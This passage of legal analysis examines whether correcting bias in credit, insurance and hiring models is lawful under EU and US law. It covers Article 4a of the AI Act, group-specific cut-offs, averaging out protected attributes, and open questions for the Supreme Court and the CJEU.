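Article 4a of the AI Act lets firms process special-category data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, but it does not make the corrected model lawful. Suppose a lender collects ethnic data under the article and finds that its model rejects most applicants from one ethnic group. If it then adopts a model that uses rent records, it applies one rule to everyone and very probably complies with equality law. If it instead lowers the approval threshold for that group, it treats applicants differently because of their ethnic origin. However carefully the lender handled the data, that is direct discrimination unless national law permits it as positive action.

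Separate cut-offs also fit poorly with Article 4a, because a firm using them needs the ethnic origin of every new applicant for as long as the model is in use, whereas the article requires firms to delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The Consumer Credit Directive separately bans the use of special-category data to assess consumers.

That ban may also cover averaging. A lender that trains with ethnic origin and then averages it out has corrected a bias, which Article 4a allows, but ethnic data helped to set the weights the lender now uses to decide who gets a loan. The better reading is that the ban doesn't apply, because a lender begins to assess a consumer only when it scores that person, and the finished model contains no ethnic data, though a supervisor could disagree.

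The law is much clearer for sex, which is not special-category data. If an insurer averages sex out of its prices, a man and a woman with the same other features pay the same amount. This complies with the wording of Directive 2004/113 and removes the part of the price that came from sex.

### The rulings that would settle it

In the United States, the most important open question is whether a firm discriminates when it chooses the fairer of two equally accurate, neutral models because it is fairer. If the Supreme Court holds that motive alone makes the choice discriminatory, even the mildest correction becomes unlawful when its purpose is to narrow a racial gap. If it holds that a firm discriminates only when it also applies a different rule to each group, penalties and averaging become much safer in hiring.

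*Ricci* also left open whether the Constitution ever allows an employer to discriminate to avoid disparate-impact liability. The lawsuits over Regulation B could restore special purpose programmes, but they are unlikely to decide whether lenders may use race to train an ordinary credit model.

In Europe, the CJEU would have to decide whether a rejected applicant from the ethnic majority can challenge a model that applies the same rule to everyone but whose developers used ethnic data to set its weights. It would also have to decide how far a private lender may go under national positive action law. Firms cannot refer these questions to the Court themselves. A national court must do so during a dispute, so the answers depend on an applicant finding out that a firm corrected its model and suing over it.
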